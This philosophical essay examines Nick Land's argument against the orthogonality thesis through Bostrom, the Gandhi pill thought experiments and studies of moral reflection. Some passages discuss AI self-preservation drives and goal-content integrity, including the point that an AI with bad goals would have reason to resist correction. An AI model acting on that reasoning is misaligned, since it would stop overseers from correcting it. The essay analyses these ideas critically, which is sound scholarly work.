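# Must intelligence be valued for its own sake? Intelligence, volition and the orthogonality thesis

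## The claim that intelligence must value itself, and the thesis it opposes

The orthogonality thesis is the view that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate aims are independent, so a brilliant mind could have an aim as pointless as making paperclips. Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on it when they argue that a machine could outthink every human without coming to care about any of them. The British philosopher Nick Land rejects the thesis. "Intelligence, to become anything, has to be a value for itself," he wrote in a blog post called "More thought", and he held that intelligence and volition (roughly, wanting) are intertwined. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *Book review: Xenosystems*, replied that Land's claim seems true of humans and over short timescales, but that it is hard to rule out idealised optimisers that separate fact from value, because such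 optimisers "already think a lot" and would do much the same after a bit more reflection.

Land is best known for accelerationism, the doctrine that capitalism and technology ought to speed up. According to the art journal e-flux, he sees capitalism as the real agent of history, which may one day discard humanity as a drag on a planetary intelligence. He published the relevant posts on his now-defunct blog Xenosystems, and Passage Publishing has issued a selection as a book with the same title. Taylor, who reviewed the book on the forum LessWrong, used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. She therefore comes from the camp that Land attacks, though she thinks he is right about a good deal.

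Some ordinary words have special meanings in both the claim and the thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding out what is true and which actions achieve a goal. Volition means what an agent wants, together with the drive that makes it act, including the drive to think. A final value (or terminal value, or final goal) is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps it get something else. Malcolm Pollack's blog post about Land, *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), gives everyday examples of instrumental values. Anyone who wants to read *Hamlet* has to learn to read, and anyone who wants to drive to Akron has to get a car.

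Taylor's "optimisers" are expected-utility maximisers. Such an agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U is the outcome's utility. Suppose one machine makes 10 paperclips for certain, while another makes 50 with probability 0.3 and otherwise none. An agent that counts each paperclip as +1 scores the machines at 10 and 15 and switches on the risky one. An agent that counts each paperclip as −1 scores them at −10 and −15 and prefers the safe one. The two agents agree about every fact but act differently. P captures all their beliefs and U all their wants, which is the separation of fact and value that Taylor has in mind. She calls these agents VNM optimisers, after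 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out when consistent preferences amount to maximising expected utility.

### The orthogonality thesis

The idea goes back at least to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who wrote that reason is and ought only to be "the slave of the passions". Reasoning can show a person how to get what she wants, but in Hume's view no belief moves her to act without a desire. Land connects the orthogonality thesis with Hume's remark.

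Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the idea into a thesis about all possible minds. He proposed that intelligence and final goals are orthogonal, meaning that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. His examples include an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and the paperclip maximiser, now the standard example. Hume's theory helps him answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at certain beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs would move it to act well. But Bostrom does not need Hume to be right. Even if beliefs sometimes motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire could override them, or a mind might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question.

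Bostrom's thesis relies on a deliberately narrow sense of "intelligence", something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be flawless at planning, which is all the thesis requires. Bostrom likewise allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully grasped them, but says a superb planner might lack the faculty for grasping them.

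Land uses the word more broadly. In a post called "What is Intelligence?" he describes it as the production of local order against the general drift towards disorder, by systems that correct their own behaviour according to how well it works. Such a process must keep itself going, more or less by definition, so it is easy to conclude that it values itself. Skill at prediction and planning doesn't include self-maintenance by definition. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "intelligence" means. Land's claim could turn out false, and is worth testing, only if the word has roughly Bostrom's meaning.

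The thesis also has exceptions, which nobody on Bostrom's side denies. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis in *General purpose intelligence* but calls it false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be an idiot!") and others are mathematically incompatible with becoming more intelligent. These exceptions support Land's view only a little. They show that a mind that stays intelligent cannot have a ruling desire to stop being intelligent, but such a mind can still be indifferent to intelligence for its own sake and keep it because it is useful.

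The thesis has a weak and a strong form. Weak orthogonality is the claim that strange combinations, such as superhuman intelligence devoted to paperclips, are possible. Strong orthogonality is the claim that pursuing a strange goal adds no special difficulty to building or being an intelligent agent. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article for the reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky allows only one source of difficulty, which is how hard the goal itself is to compute. He imagines an alien who credibly offers a million dollars of new wealth for each paperclip that people make. People would have no unusual trouble working out what to do. They would ask how many paperclips a plan yields, then look for a plan that yields more. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could ask the same questions and get the same answers.

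The story is convincing about planning but less so about where the planner comes from. The people in it have brains that developed with curiosity, hunger and ambition, and paperclips matter to them only later, as a way to get money. The alien's offer gives no evidence about whether a mind could have become that capable with paperclips as its only final value from the beginning.

Neither form of the thesis is a forecast of which goals intelligent agents will have, so showing that paperclip maximisers are improbable does not refute weak orthogonality. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a shift in Armstrong's paper from a claim about which goals are possible to one that seems to be about which are likely. Armstrong first argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He then writes that high intelligence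 puts extremely little constraint on what the goal could be, which a reader may easily take to mean that all goals are about equally likely. Bostrom also notes that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for someone who knows how to build the intelligence.

Land and Bostrom agree that an advanced agent with almost any goal has reason to want more intelligence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems will tend to have certain "basic drives" unless someone deliberately counteracts them. They will try to preserve themselves, acquire resources, use those resources efficiently and improve themselves, because all of this is useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word "drive", because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Nearly everyone has good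 reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say that a normal person has a drive to do it. Land and Bostrom disagree about whether an advanced agent could want intelligence only as a means to its other goals.

One of Bostrom's convergent aims, goal-content integrity, counts directly against Land's view. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom thinks this aim is in a sense more basic than survival, since a software agent that can copy itself may not mind losing one particular body. He allows that an agent might sometimes change its final goals on purpose, for instance by coming to value keeping promises for its own sake so that others will trust it in a bargain. But on his account the agent judges even this change by the goals it already has.

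### Land's case against it

Part of Land's quarrel with the thesis is political. He was writing for neoreaction, an anti-democratic internet movement. One of its members, the former MIRI employee Michael Anissimov, had argued that the economy should serve something beyond itself. Land replied in "Monkey Business" (2013) that, in modern history, people build tools for their own purposes and then the growth of the tools becomes the purpose. He thinks capitalism already works this way and expects intelligence to do the same.

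Land makes the general argument in "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes at length. Orthogonalists, Land writes, treat values as "transcendent in relation to intelligence", as orders given to it from outside. Yet they admit that some values, the Omohundro drives, come with advanced intelligence whatever its orders are. Land then goes further than any orthogonalist would and claims that these drives are the only real purposes there are. He supports this with a historical claim: "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." Hypertrophy means overgrowth. For example, evolution gave people a taste for company or for justice because these helped their ancestors leave descendants, but the taste outgrew its use, and people now want company and justice for their own sake.

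This is plausible as history, and Pollack says so, though he disagrees with Land's conclusion. But it fits poorly with the claim it is meant to support. If instrumental values can overgrow into final ones, then there are final values other than the Omohundro drives, and a person's love for her friends is one, whatever its origin. The sentence also describes only what nature has generated so far, and an engineer building a machine with a peculiar goal need not repeat evolution's route. Pollack also objects that if nature contains no purpose above the drives, then nothing in nature forbids him to choose whatever goals he likes, which is close to the orthogonalists' original position.

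The argument in "Stupid Monsters" is distinct from the one about the history of values. Land argues that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is not really conceivable because advanced thinking, in his view, is always also "an action upon itself". He thinks a mind able to redesign its own methods will also scrutinise its goals, and would reject a goal like making paperclips. As evidence he offers two failed attempts to bind minds to a goal from outside. Evolution did not make humans care about spreading their genes above all else, and Moses's commandments were not much more successful.

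Taylor does not find this a strong argument against the theoretical possibility of a paperclip maximiser, and she points out that Yudkowsky uses the same fact about evolution to explain why it is hard to give an AI the goals one wants. The evidence fits both readings. Humans did escape the "goal" of spreading their genes, but most came to value families, sport, religion and many other things, without making intelligence their highest value. The example supports the claim that a mind may drop the goal its maker intended, but it gives little reason to expect that intelligence will replace that goal.

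In "Intelligence and the Good" Land moves from what minds must want to what is good. Someone who notices his own stupidity can learn to accept it or look for a way out, and Land thinks that even a dim and confused struggle towards more intelligence is good in itself. Taylor is inclined to agree. But one can agree and still think that an intelligent agent could exist without valuing intelligence in this way.

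### Four claims in one sentence

With these posts side by side, "has to be a value for itself" turns out to cover at least four separate claims:

- The starting claim: thinking happens only if the thinker wants to think.
- The growth claim: a mind becomes highly intelligent only if it values learning or intelligence for its own sake.
- The revision claim: thinking changes what the thinker wants.
- The selection claim: minds that put intelligence first displace minds that put anything else first.

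An ordinary case shows that the two claims differ. Ana, a clerk, takes evening classes in mathematics because an insurance company will pay her more if she passes its exams. The starting claim fits her well, since she opens the textbook on evenings when she wants to make progress and watches television on the others. But although she does want to think, she wants to only for the sake of the salary.

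Her classmate Ben never comes to enjoy the subject. He takes every exam for the money and becomes the best analyst in the building. If people like Ben exist, the growth claim is false as a general rule, but the starting claim is still true of him, since he too had to want to sit down and work. Ana, meanwhile, finds after two years that she loves mathematics, and she turns down a better-paid job in management to keep doing it. The revision claim is true of her, since her studies changed what she wanted. But thinking can change what a person wants without making her want to think. The revision claim would have been just as true of Ana if a year with mortality tables had persuaded her to work less and see more of her children.

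The selection claim is about the company. If employees who love mathematics keep outperforming the rest, the company will promote them, and in twenty years the department may consist only of such people, even if no employee's attitude to mathematics ever changed. If the company mainly rewards punctual reports, employees like Ben will stay.

Land moves between these claims without saying so. In "Will-to-Think", he writes that a will to think that cannot make itself wanted "cannot make itself at all". This is the starting claim, and Ana's salary satisfies it. Taylor similarly says that the will to think is compatible with other values, such as wanting friends, as long as those values also give the person a motive to think. "Stupid Monsters" depends on the revision claim and, less openly, on the growth claim. When Land asks who will win, those who decide to think or those who decide not to,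 he has moved to the selection claim. The sentence in "More thought" says that intelligence must be a final value if it is to amount to anything. Of the claims about a single mind, only the growth claim is strong enough to support that. The starting claim is the one nearly everyone will grant, and I suspect much of the sentence's appeal comes from it.

### What Taylor concedes and what she denies

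Taylor concedes the human case because she thinks human values are unfinished. In her view, they do not even apply to most of the actual universe until thought has worked them out, although people talk as if their values were fixed and they used thought only to pursue them. She asks what arrangement of the stars a rabbit would prefer. The rabbit has no preference because it cannot represent the question, and people are in the same position about many things they have not yet thought about. This is compatible with Bostrom's remark that humans often seem happy to let their final values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. So thinking a little longer can change what a person does, because she may learn new facts or settle what she wants.

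The ideal optimiser differs from her in two respects, and Taylor's sentence mentions both. First, it has already done a great deal of thinking. Suppose an agent rates one option at 6 and another at 5.5. If the agent is a person who has thought about the matter for one evening, each rating might easily be wrong by 2, and a second evening could reverse the choice. If it is an optimiser that has already used nearly all the evidence there is, each rating might be wrong by 0.01, and another hour of thought will almost certainly not change the choice. Second, the optimiser keeps its utilities separate from its probabilities, so the extra hour may change its beliefs but not what it ultimately wants.

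The fixed utilities count against the revision claim, at least as a claim about every possible mind. The long head start in thinking counts against the more modest idea that an intelligent agent must always want to think more than it has so far. Later in the review, Taylor writes that she has no good reason to doubt that a close approximation of such an agent is theoretically possible, but that she is much less sure whether it is feasible or probable. She thinks Land defeats the loose kind of orthogonality, on which intelligence ought to serve the values humans already have, but does not refute Yudkowsky's version, which is barely about humans. Elsewhere she defends a position between Land's and Bostrom's, which she calls obliqueness.

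Her reply does not address Land's claim about growth. Her counterexample is a mind that has finished most of its thinking, while Land was writing about what intelligence needs in order "to become anything". Such an optimiser could go on caring only about paperclips, but that does not settle whether it could have become so intelligent while caring about nothing else.

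## Gandhi and the pill that makes him cleverer

Taylor calls "Will-to-Think" probably Land's best essay against orthogonality. For its main example, Land took a story about Gandhi and a pill from his opponents and changed it so that it seemed to support his own side.

### The pill Gandhi refuses

In Yudkowsky's original story, someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want anyone to be killed and knows that people will die if he takes it. He would still refuse if the pill also removed all remorse, because he wants to keep people alive and doesn't care that he might be content as a murderer.

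The expected utility of taking the pill depends on which utility function is used to calculate it. Suppose Gandhi counts each killing as −1, and that after taking the pill he would commit five killings and count each as +1. Taking the pill is worth +5 by his later values but −5 by his present ones. He has only his present values to choose with, so he compares −5 with the 0 he gets by refusing. The same reasoning applies to bad or pointless values. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a modification that made it want staples, because the world would then have fewer paperclips.

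People who worry about AI care about the example because an advanced AI may be able to rewrite its own code. If it reasons as Gandhi does, it could become far more intelligent and still want what it wanted at the start. Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity rests on the same reasoning. This is good news if the AI's original goals were good, but if they were bad, the AI has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct them.

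The argument assumes that the agent cares about what happens in the world and not merely about being satisfied. An agent that wanted only to have its desires fulfilled, whatever they were, would happily take a pill that made it want something easy. The argument also assumes that the agent has some idea of what the pill will do, and that it has no strong wish to want different things. Many people do have such a wish. A short-tempered father, for example, may want to become someone who doesn't get angry at small annoyances, and he would take a pill for that at once. Bostrom accepts this kind of exception, because some agents have final goals about their own goals.

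Refusing isn't always wise, either. A contributor to LessWrong imagined a man called Charlie, who is severely depressed and certain that life is meaningless and will never improve. Charlie would refuse a pill that cured him permanently and without side effects, because he doesn't want his future self to live under the delusion that everything is fine. He reasons much as Gandhi does, though part of what he protects is a belief. Most people would still hope that he takes the pill. The original Gandhi story explains why an agent with settled values will tend to protect them, but not whether those values deserve protection.

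### The pill Land offers him

Land thinks the story is "more of an obstacle than an aid to thought", because it assumes Gandhi can judge the change before it happens. In Land's version, Gandhi can take a pill that will "vastly enhance his cognitive capabilities" but may also lead him to revise what he wants, perhaps radically, in directions he can't anticipate. He can't think the revision through beforehand, because he would need the pill to do that. Land calls the desire to take this pill the will-to-think.

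The essay is a reply to Nyan, a neoreactionary blogger who had asked separately whether an unconstrained intelligence explosion, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, is possible, feasible and desirable. Land thinks these questions are hard to keep apart, because if the starting claim is true, one can't settle whether runaway intelligence could happen before asking whether anyone should want it.

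His argument about the pill has roughly these steps:

1. Gandhi must either take the pill or refuse it. Land calls this "a Boolean dilemma", meaning that the answer is yes or no.
2. If Gandhi refuses because his values might change, he is trusting those values above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing.
3. But nobody can consider whether to trust thought without thinking. As Land puts it, "We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding."
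4. Refusal is therefore "self-destructively contradictory", and a person who thinks consistently will take the pill.

Land adds that refusal is unsustainable in practice, because people who decide to think will defeat those who decide not to. This selection claim would matter even if the rest of the argument failed, but it can't repair the argument. If clever people without scruples tend to defeat kind people, a kind person has a reason to worry, and perhaps to arm herself, but she hasn't contradicted herself by being kind.

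Taylor is inclined to agree with Land about the dilemma. "Sure, I'll take that pill," she writes. She thinks values are obviously better when a person has thought about them. She sees few ways out of the dilemma for a human being, other than claiming to have values that no amount of thinking would change.

The third step is the weakest. Someone who thinks about a question has agreed only to think about that question, for now, with the mind she has, which doesn't commit her to the view that thinking matters more than anything else. A mathematician can think carefully about whether to stay up all night working on a proof and conclude that she should go to bed. She has used thought to decide to stop thinking for the night, and there is no contradiction in that. Gandhi can likewise think about the pill and decide against it. Land's argument does work against someone who claims to have worked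 out, by careful reasoning, that reasoning should never be trusted, but Gandhi needn't claim that.

The phrase "trust above intelligence" in the second step is also ambiguous, because trusting someone's ability is different from trusting her aims. A man may think his lawyer far cleverer than he is and follow her advice on every point of law. If he then learns that she has started working for the other side, her cleverness becomes a reason to stop listening to her. Similarly, Gandhi may believe that his enhanced self will be right about nearly everything, including which actions save lives, and still refuse the pill because he worries that this person will no longer try to save them.

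Land ends the essay with a different and, I think, better argument. He uses the name Pythia, after the priestess who gave the oracles at Delphi, for a superhuman intelligence free to go wherever its thinking leads. He argues that a superior mind would better solve any problem a person has, so whatever people consistently want "leads through Pythia", and therefore what they really want is Pythia. The premise is plausible for many problems, but it makes intelligence only an instrumental value, which Bostrom would happily accept, while in the conclusion Land treats it as a final value. The premise also fails if Pythia loses interest in the problem that led someone to consult her.

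### What Gandhi's present values recommend

A simple calculation suggests that, contrary to the second step, Gandhi can choose without ranking intelligence against his other values. Suppose he cares only about saving lives. Without the pill he will save 10. With it he will save 100 if his values survive, which has probability p, and none if they don't. Taking the pill therefore saves an expected 100p lives, so he should take it whenever p exceeds 0.10, which means whenever the risk of losing his values is below 90%.

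Things look different if a changed Gandhi would be dangerous. Suppose that he would cost 100 lives instead of merely failing to save any. The expected result of taking the pill is then 100p − 100(1 − p), and it beats 10 only when p exceeds 0.55. In general, if he saves b lives without the pill and g lives with it when his values survive, and costs c lives when they don't, he should take the pill when

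p > (b + c) / (g + c)

A stronger pill increases the gain g, but it may well increase c too, because intelligence is useful for harm as well as for good. So even a very strong pill may not be worth taking. Suppose g and c are always equal and b stays at 10. With a weak pill, which would let Gandhi save 20 lives or cause 20 deaths, he needs p to be above 0.75. For 100 lives the threshold is 0.55, and for 1,000 it is 0.505. It approaches one half but never falls below it. With a very strong pill, the 10 lives he would have saved anyway hardly matter, and his decision depends almost entirely on whether his values are more likely to survive than not.

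Gandhi gives intelligence no value for its own sake in this calculation. He takes the pill in some cases and refuses it in others, but in both he counts only lives. So even if every sensible person would take Land's pill, this wouldn't show that they value intelligence above everything else, since they may simply think the odds are good.

Land could reply that Gandhi can't do this calculation, because the revisions are unforeseeable and so he can't know p. But a person can estimate how often something happens without understanding how it happens. Patients can learn that a drug causes headaches in one person in twenty, although few of them could explain why. If 50 kind people had already taken the pill and 40 of them were still kind, Gandhi would have some reason to put p near 0.8, even if he couldn't follow any of their new thoughts. This evidence would be imperfect, since a clever person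 who had stopped being kind might hide it.

Even if Gandhi is the first to take the pill and has no evidence about its effects, his ignorance doesn't favour taking it. If he treats the two outcomes as equally likely, he should take it when a changed Gandhi would merely be useless (0.5 is above 0.10) and refuse it when a changed Gandhi would lead to 100 deaths (0.5 is below 0.55). If he goes by the worst that could happen, he should refuse in both cases. To get from "nobody knows what the pill will do to his values" to "he should take it", Land needs the further premise that whatever a more intelligent mind comes to want is better, which is what the story was supposed to establish.

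A more serious reply is that the scoring unfairly counts every change in Gandhi's values as a loss, when some changes might be discoveries. In 1928 the real Gandhi, whose creed was non-violence towards all living things, had a doctor give a lethal injection to a calf that was dying in great pain at his ashram. Many Hindus were outraged, but Gandhi argued in his weekly *Young India* that a merciful killing could itself be an act of non-violence. He thought that he had understood his values better, though a follower who measured them by the rule "never kill an animal" would have said that they had not survived.

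The calculation can allow for this. Gandhi can count his values as surviving if they change in a way that he would now accept once he saw the reasons, and p is then the probability that his values either stay the same or change in that way. Taylor's point that human values are unfinished also fits, since much of what looks like a change may be an existing value applied to a new case. That leaves changes that the present Gandhi would reject however well he understood them. For example, he might become fascinated by number theory and stop caring whether anyone starves. Land has to say that Gandhi should accept even this if it comes from greater intelligence, but the pill story gives Gandhi no reason to accept it.

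One commenter on Taylor's review defended Land by pointing to human history. The commenter argued that the earliest humans would not have understood or shared our values, and that we should think ourselves lucky they didn't hold back. Hardly anyone would want civilisation undone, but we judge it by values that the same process produced. A Gandhi who had taken Yudkowsky's pill would also be glad that he took it. His approval can't show that the change was good, because he would probably approve either way.

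### Ways to become cleverer without the pill

The best-known objection to the first step comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor. In a comment on Taylor's review, he wrote that the word "Boolean" immediately struck him as false, because Gandhi has more than two options. Gandhi could look for other ways to increase his intelligence and choose the one least likely to subvert his values. He could work on metaethics first, to better understand what preserving his values would mean. Or he could work on what Dai calls metaphilosophy and try to learn which methods of thinking lead to correct philosophical conclusions before applying any of them to his own values.

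These options can make a large difference. Suppose that after taking the strong pill, Gandhi would save 100 lives if his values survived and cause 100 deaths if they didn't. If both outcomes are equally likely, the expected result is 0, whereas refusing the pill saves 10 lives. Suppose a course of study would make him less brilliant than the pill would, so that he could save or take only 40 lives, but would leave his values intact with probability 0.9. Its expected result is 36 − 4 = 32 lives saved. Gandhi would refuse if he considered only the strong pill, and Land would accuse him of choosing stupidity. Considering the course of study as well would lead him to become more intelligent while losing very little of what he cares about.

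Gandhi might do better still by waiting. Suppose a test could show in advance whether the pill will change him, but 2 people would die because of the delay. Half the time the result is good and he saves 100 lives, and half the time it is bad and he saves his usual 10. That averages 55, or 53 after subtracting the 2 deaths. An ideal agent never expects to do worse by learning something when learning it has no downside, and here the benefit of the information far outweighs the harm from the delay. Land stipulates that no such test exists for his pill. He can do that in a thought experiment, but the stipulation must also hold for the real choices the experiment is meant to illuminate, and Dai's options are available to anyone with access to a library.

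Land might answer that the smaller options only postpone the dilemma. Gandhi can accept or refuse each course of study, and each might indeed change his values. But with a series of small decisions, he can stop after each step and examine how he has changed, which a single large decision doesn't allow. If the first year of study makes him noticeably colder, he may still care enough about others to object to the change.

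In her answer to Dai, Taylor accepted that Land is overconfident and that the pill isn't very realistic. But the lesson she drew was that thinking a lot about metaethics and similar subjects will in practice change a person's values. She therefore saw Dai's careful alternatives as slow versions of the pill, and less safe than they look.

Dai did not think this was necessarily true. Some people think about metaethics, conclude that there are no moral facts, and decide that they should keep the values they have. He called this conclusion overconfident, but said the fact that people reach it shows that nobody yet knows whether correct thinking about metaethics must change what a person values. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, made a related point in another LessWrong discussion of Land. He said he could learn most new mathematics without changing any of his values, and that when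 a thought does change some of them, the change generally accords with his more abstract and stable values. If that is right, Taylor's remark holds for some kinds of thinking much more than for others. Learning mathematics presumably makes people better thinkers too, so even a large gain in ability need not change their values much.

However, small changes can add up even if each is acceptable at the time. Scott Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, tells a third story about Gandhi. Someone offers him a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He could do a great deal of good with the money and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone, so he accepts. When the offer comes again, he is already slightly less reluctant to murder than he was the first time. If he keeps accepting, he ends up as someone the original Gandhi would have done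 almost anything to avoid becoming. Alexander advises choosing a limit in advance, say 95% of the original reluctance, and finding some way to bind oneself to it.

Slow study carries the same danger. Suppose each year of reflection has an independent 98% chance of leaving Gandhi with values he would have accepted at the start. The chance falls to about 82% after ten years and just under 55% after thirty. In the dangerous case above, the second figure is too low to justify the pill. Reviewing his values every year helps only if he compares them with the values he started with, not with last year's.

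Taylor doesn't think people should fear this. In a later comment she wrote that people should think about what is valuable and trust the values they reach on reflection more than the ones they have now. She said people could choose whether to do so, though she agrees with Land that those who don't will be at a disadvantage in the long run. Her advice is easier to follow if reflection mostly corrects and fills in people's existing values than if it mostly replaces them.

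### How much reflection changes people

Researchers can study how much ordinary thinking changes people, though they can't study the pill. The results are hard to interpret, because someone who thinks about a moral question and then acts differently may have acquired a new final value, or she may have kept her old values and changed her mind about what serves them. A woman who stops buying a brand of chocolate after reading about child labour probably cared about children all along. Only a new final value would support the revision claim as Land needs it, because orthogonalists have always agreed that thinking changes beliefs and that new beliefs change conduct.

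In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether a philosophy class could change what students eat. They assigned 1,332 students in four large classes to one of two topics. The first group read an article on the ethics of eating meat, could watch a related video, and met a teaching assistant for a 50-minute group discussion. The second group did the same with charitable giving. In a later questionnaire with 1,032 usable responses, 43% of the first group agreed that it is unethical to eat the meat of factory-farmed animals, compared with 29% of the second.

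People's reports of what they eat are notoriously unreliable, so the researchers also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. They looked at purchases of $4.99 or more, which were likely to be meals. Among students who had studied meat, the share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% after it. Among those who had studied charity, it stayed at 52%. The researchers had also given out food vouchers to measure students' choices, but too few students used them for the researchers to detect any effect.

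The same three researchers ran a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), with 730 students in three large classes. All the students read an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it in small groups, and half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Before the class, 37% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and a few days afterward 54% did. The film made no detectable difference to these opinions. The researchers had receipts for 113 of the students. Among their purchases of $4.99 or more, the share with meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it stayed constant among 226 other students who had not taken part. This comparison is weaker than the one in the first study because the researchers did not randomly assign those 226 students, but the drop is about the same size as in that study.

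So an hour or two of reading and discussion can change what some people do, by roughly one meal in every eleven to fourteen. It is less clear whether the teaching changed what anyone wants for its own sake. Rachels starts from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, which most students will have believed before they enrolled. He then argues that meat production causes a great deal of pain and that enjoying the taste is not a good enough reason. A student who is persuaded has learned what follows from a principle they already held. Some students may also have begun to care about animals for the first time, but their receipts would look the same. The researchers said it was still unclear which part of the teaching had influenced the students.

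Another experiment makes the more modest reading easier to believe. In *Eating to save the planet*, Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante (2020) had some undergraduates attend a 50-minute talk about how meat production contributes to global warming and how eating less meat benefits health, while others heard a talk on an unrelated subject. The first group's probability of buying meat in the college dining halls fell by 4.6 percentage points. This effect was somewhat smaller than in the philosophy classes, though the studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison. The talk mainly gave students facts relevant to their health and to a problem many of them already worried about, and people can change what they order for lunch without acquiring a new final value.

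If moral reflection improves behaviour, the effect might be much larger in professors of ethics, who reflect for a whole career, than in students whose class lasts a few weeks at most. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 philosophers who specialise in other subjects and 167 professors outside philosophy. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, eating meat, answering students' e-mails and keeping in touch with one's mother. Where they could, they checked the answers against behaviour, for example by sending the professors e-mails that looked as if they came from students and counting the replies. The ethicists held stricter opinions than the others on some issues, but they did not behave unequivocally better on any of the eight.

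The gap between opinion and conduct was most visible on eating meat. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 45% of the professors outside philosophy, a difference that could be due to chance.

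These results fit badly with the idea that more thinking reliably changes what people want, and rather well with Bostrom's suggestion that a mind could have all the right beliefs about what is good and not act on them. But the study compares different people at one time instead of following them through their careers. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics, and years of reflection have brought them up to average. The difference in opinions might also exist because people who already disapproved of eating meat were more likely to become ethicists.

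In a later survey, Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) put similar questions to 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They too found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on most issues, but vegetarianism was the exception. The ethicists disapproved of eating meat more strongly than their colleagues did, and they also reported eating less of it. Together with the students' receipts, this suggests that argument influences people unusually strongly on the subject of meat, perhaps because a person who changes her mind can easily act on it several times a day. Reflection may not influence people as much on matters where acting on a new opinion is harder.

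Schwitzgebel's explanation for the ethicists' behaviour bears directly on Land's claim. In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* (2019), he suggests that most people aim to be about as good as the people around them, rather than good by some absolute standard. A professor who concludes that eating meat is wrong sees respectable colleagues eating steak and decides that she can eat it too and still be a decent enough person. If Schwitzgebel is right, decades of argument can change her opinions a great deal without changing the aim that governs her conduct.

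## People who can think but do not start, and people paid to try harder

Neurologists have described patients who lost their drive to brain damage but kept most of their ability to reason. These patients are close to a natural test of the starting claim, that thinking requires wanting to think. Psychologists have approached the question by paying healthy people to try harder on intelligence tests. None of these researchers designed their studies to test Land's views, so the results need some interpretation.

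### Minds that wait for a question

In 1968 a healthy young man developed a brain disease after a wasp sting. It left him with involuntary movements and compulsive habits, but without the anxiety or doubt that usually accompany such habits. The case report, *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981), describes "a mental vacuum" alongside almost normal intellectual capacities. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) describes three patients with the same mental vacuum. Their intellectual capacities were normal, and their inertia lifted when someone stimulated them.

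The basal ganglia are clusters of cells deep in the brain, best known for helping to start and control movement. Laplane and Dubois (2001), in *Auto-Activation Deficit*, argued that damage to them can also prevent thoughts and feelings from arising spontaneously. Patients typically say their mind is empty when nothing stimulates them, but outside stimulation can restore normal responses.

The effects can be extreme. A 19-year-old Corsican woman had suffered carbon monoxide poisoning. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square for a short rest, and after sunset they found her in the same place. Another time she lay under a beach umbrella, did not move when the shade did, and was badly sunburnt.

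In *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease*, Habib (2004) retells her story and describes a patient of his own, a 60-year-old university professor. The professor had been very energetic, starting work at three in the morning, and had enjoyed gardening, reading and good food. Then several tiny strokes damaged the head of the caudate nucleus, a part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of his brain. Within weeks he had lost interest in everything. "I do things just because I ought to," he said, "without any liking or enthusiasm." He still taught occasionally, as a routine, and went to board meetings, where he never spoke first.

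Habib, his neurologist, followed the professor for more than seven years, and in that time the professor never started a conversation with him. He sat silent and motionless, neither bored nor anxious, until someone asked him something, and then answered briefly and very appropriately. When Habib asked what he had been thinking about in the meantime, he always gave much the same reply: "no idea, no question, no thought at all". Nobody could check this, and he may have had faint thoughts that he forgot at once. But his behaviour fits what he said, and other patients with similar damage say the same.

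He did well on most tests, showing a high level of intellectual functioning, normal concentration and intact memory. So he could still think, but he hardly ever did without prompting, rather like a language model that produces nothing until someone sends it a request.

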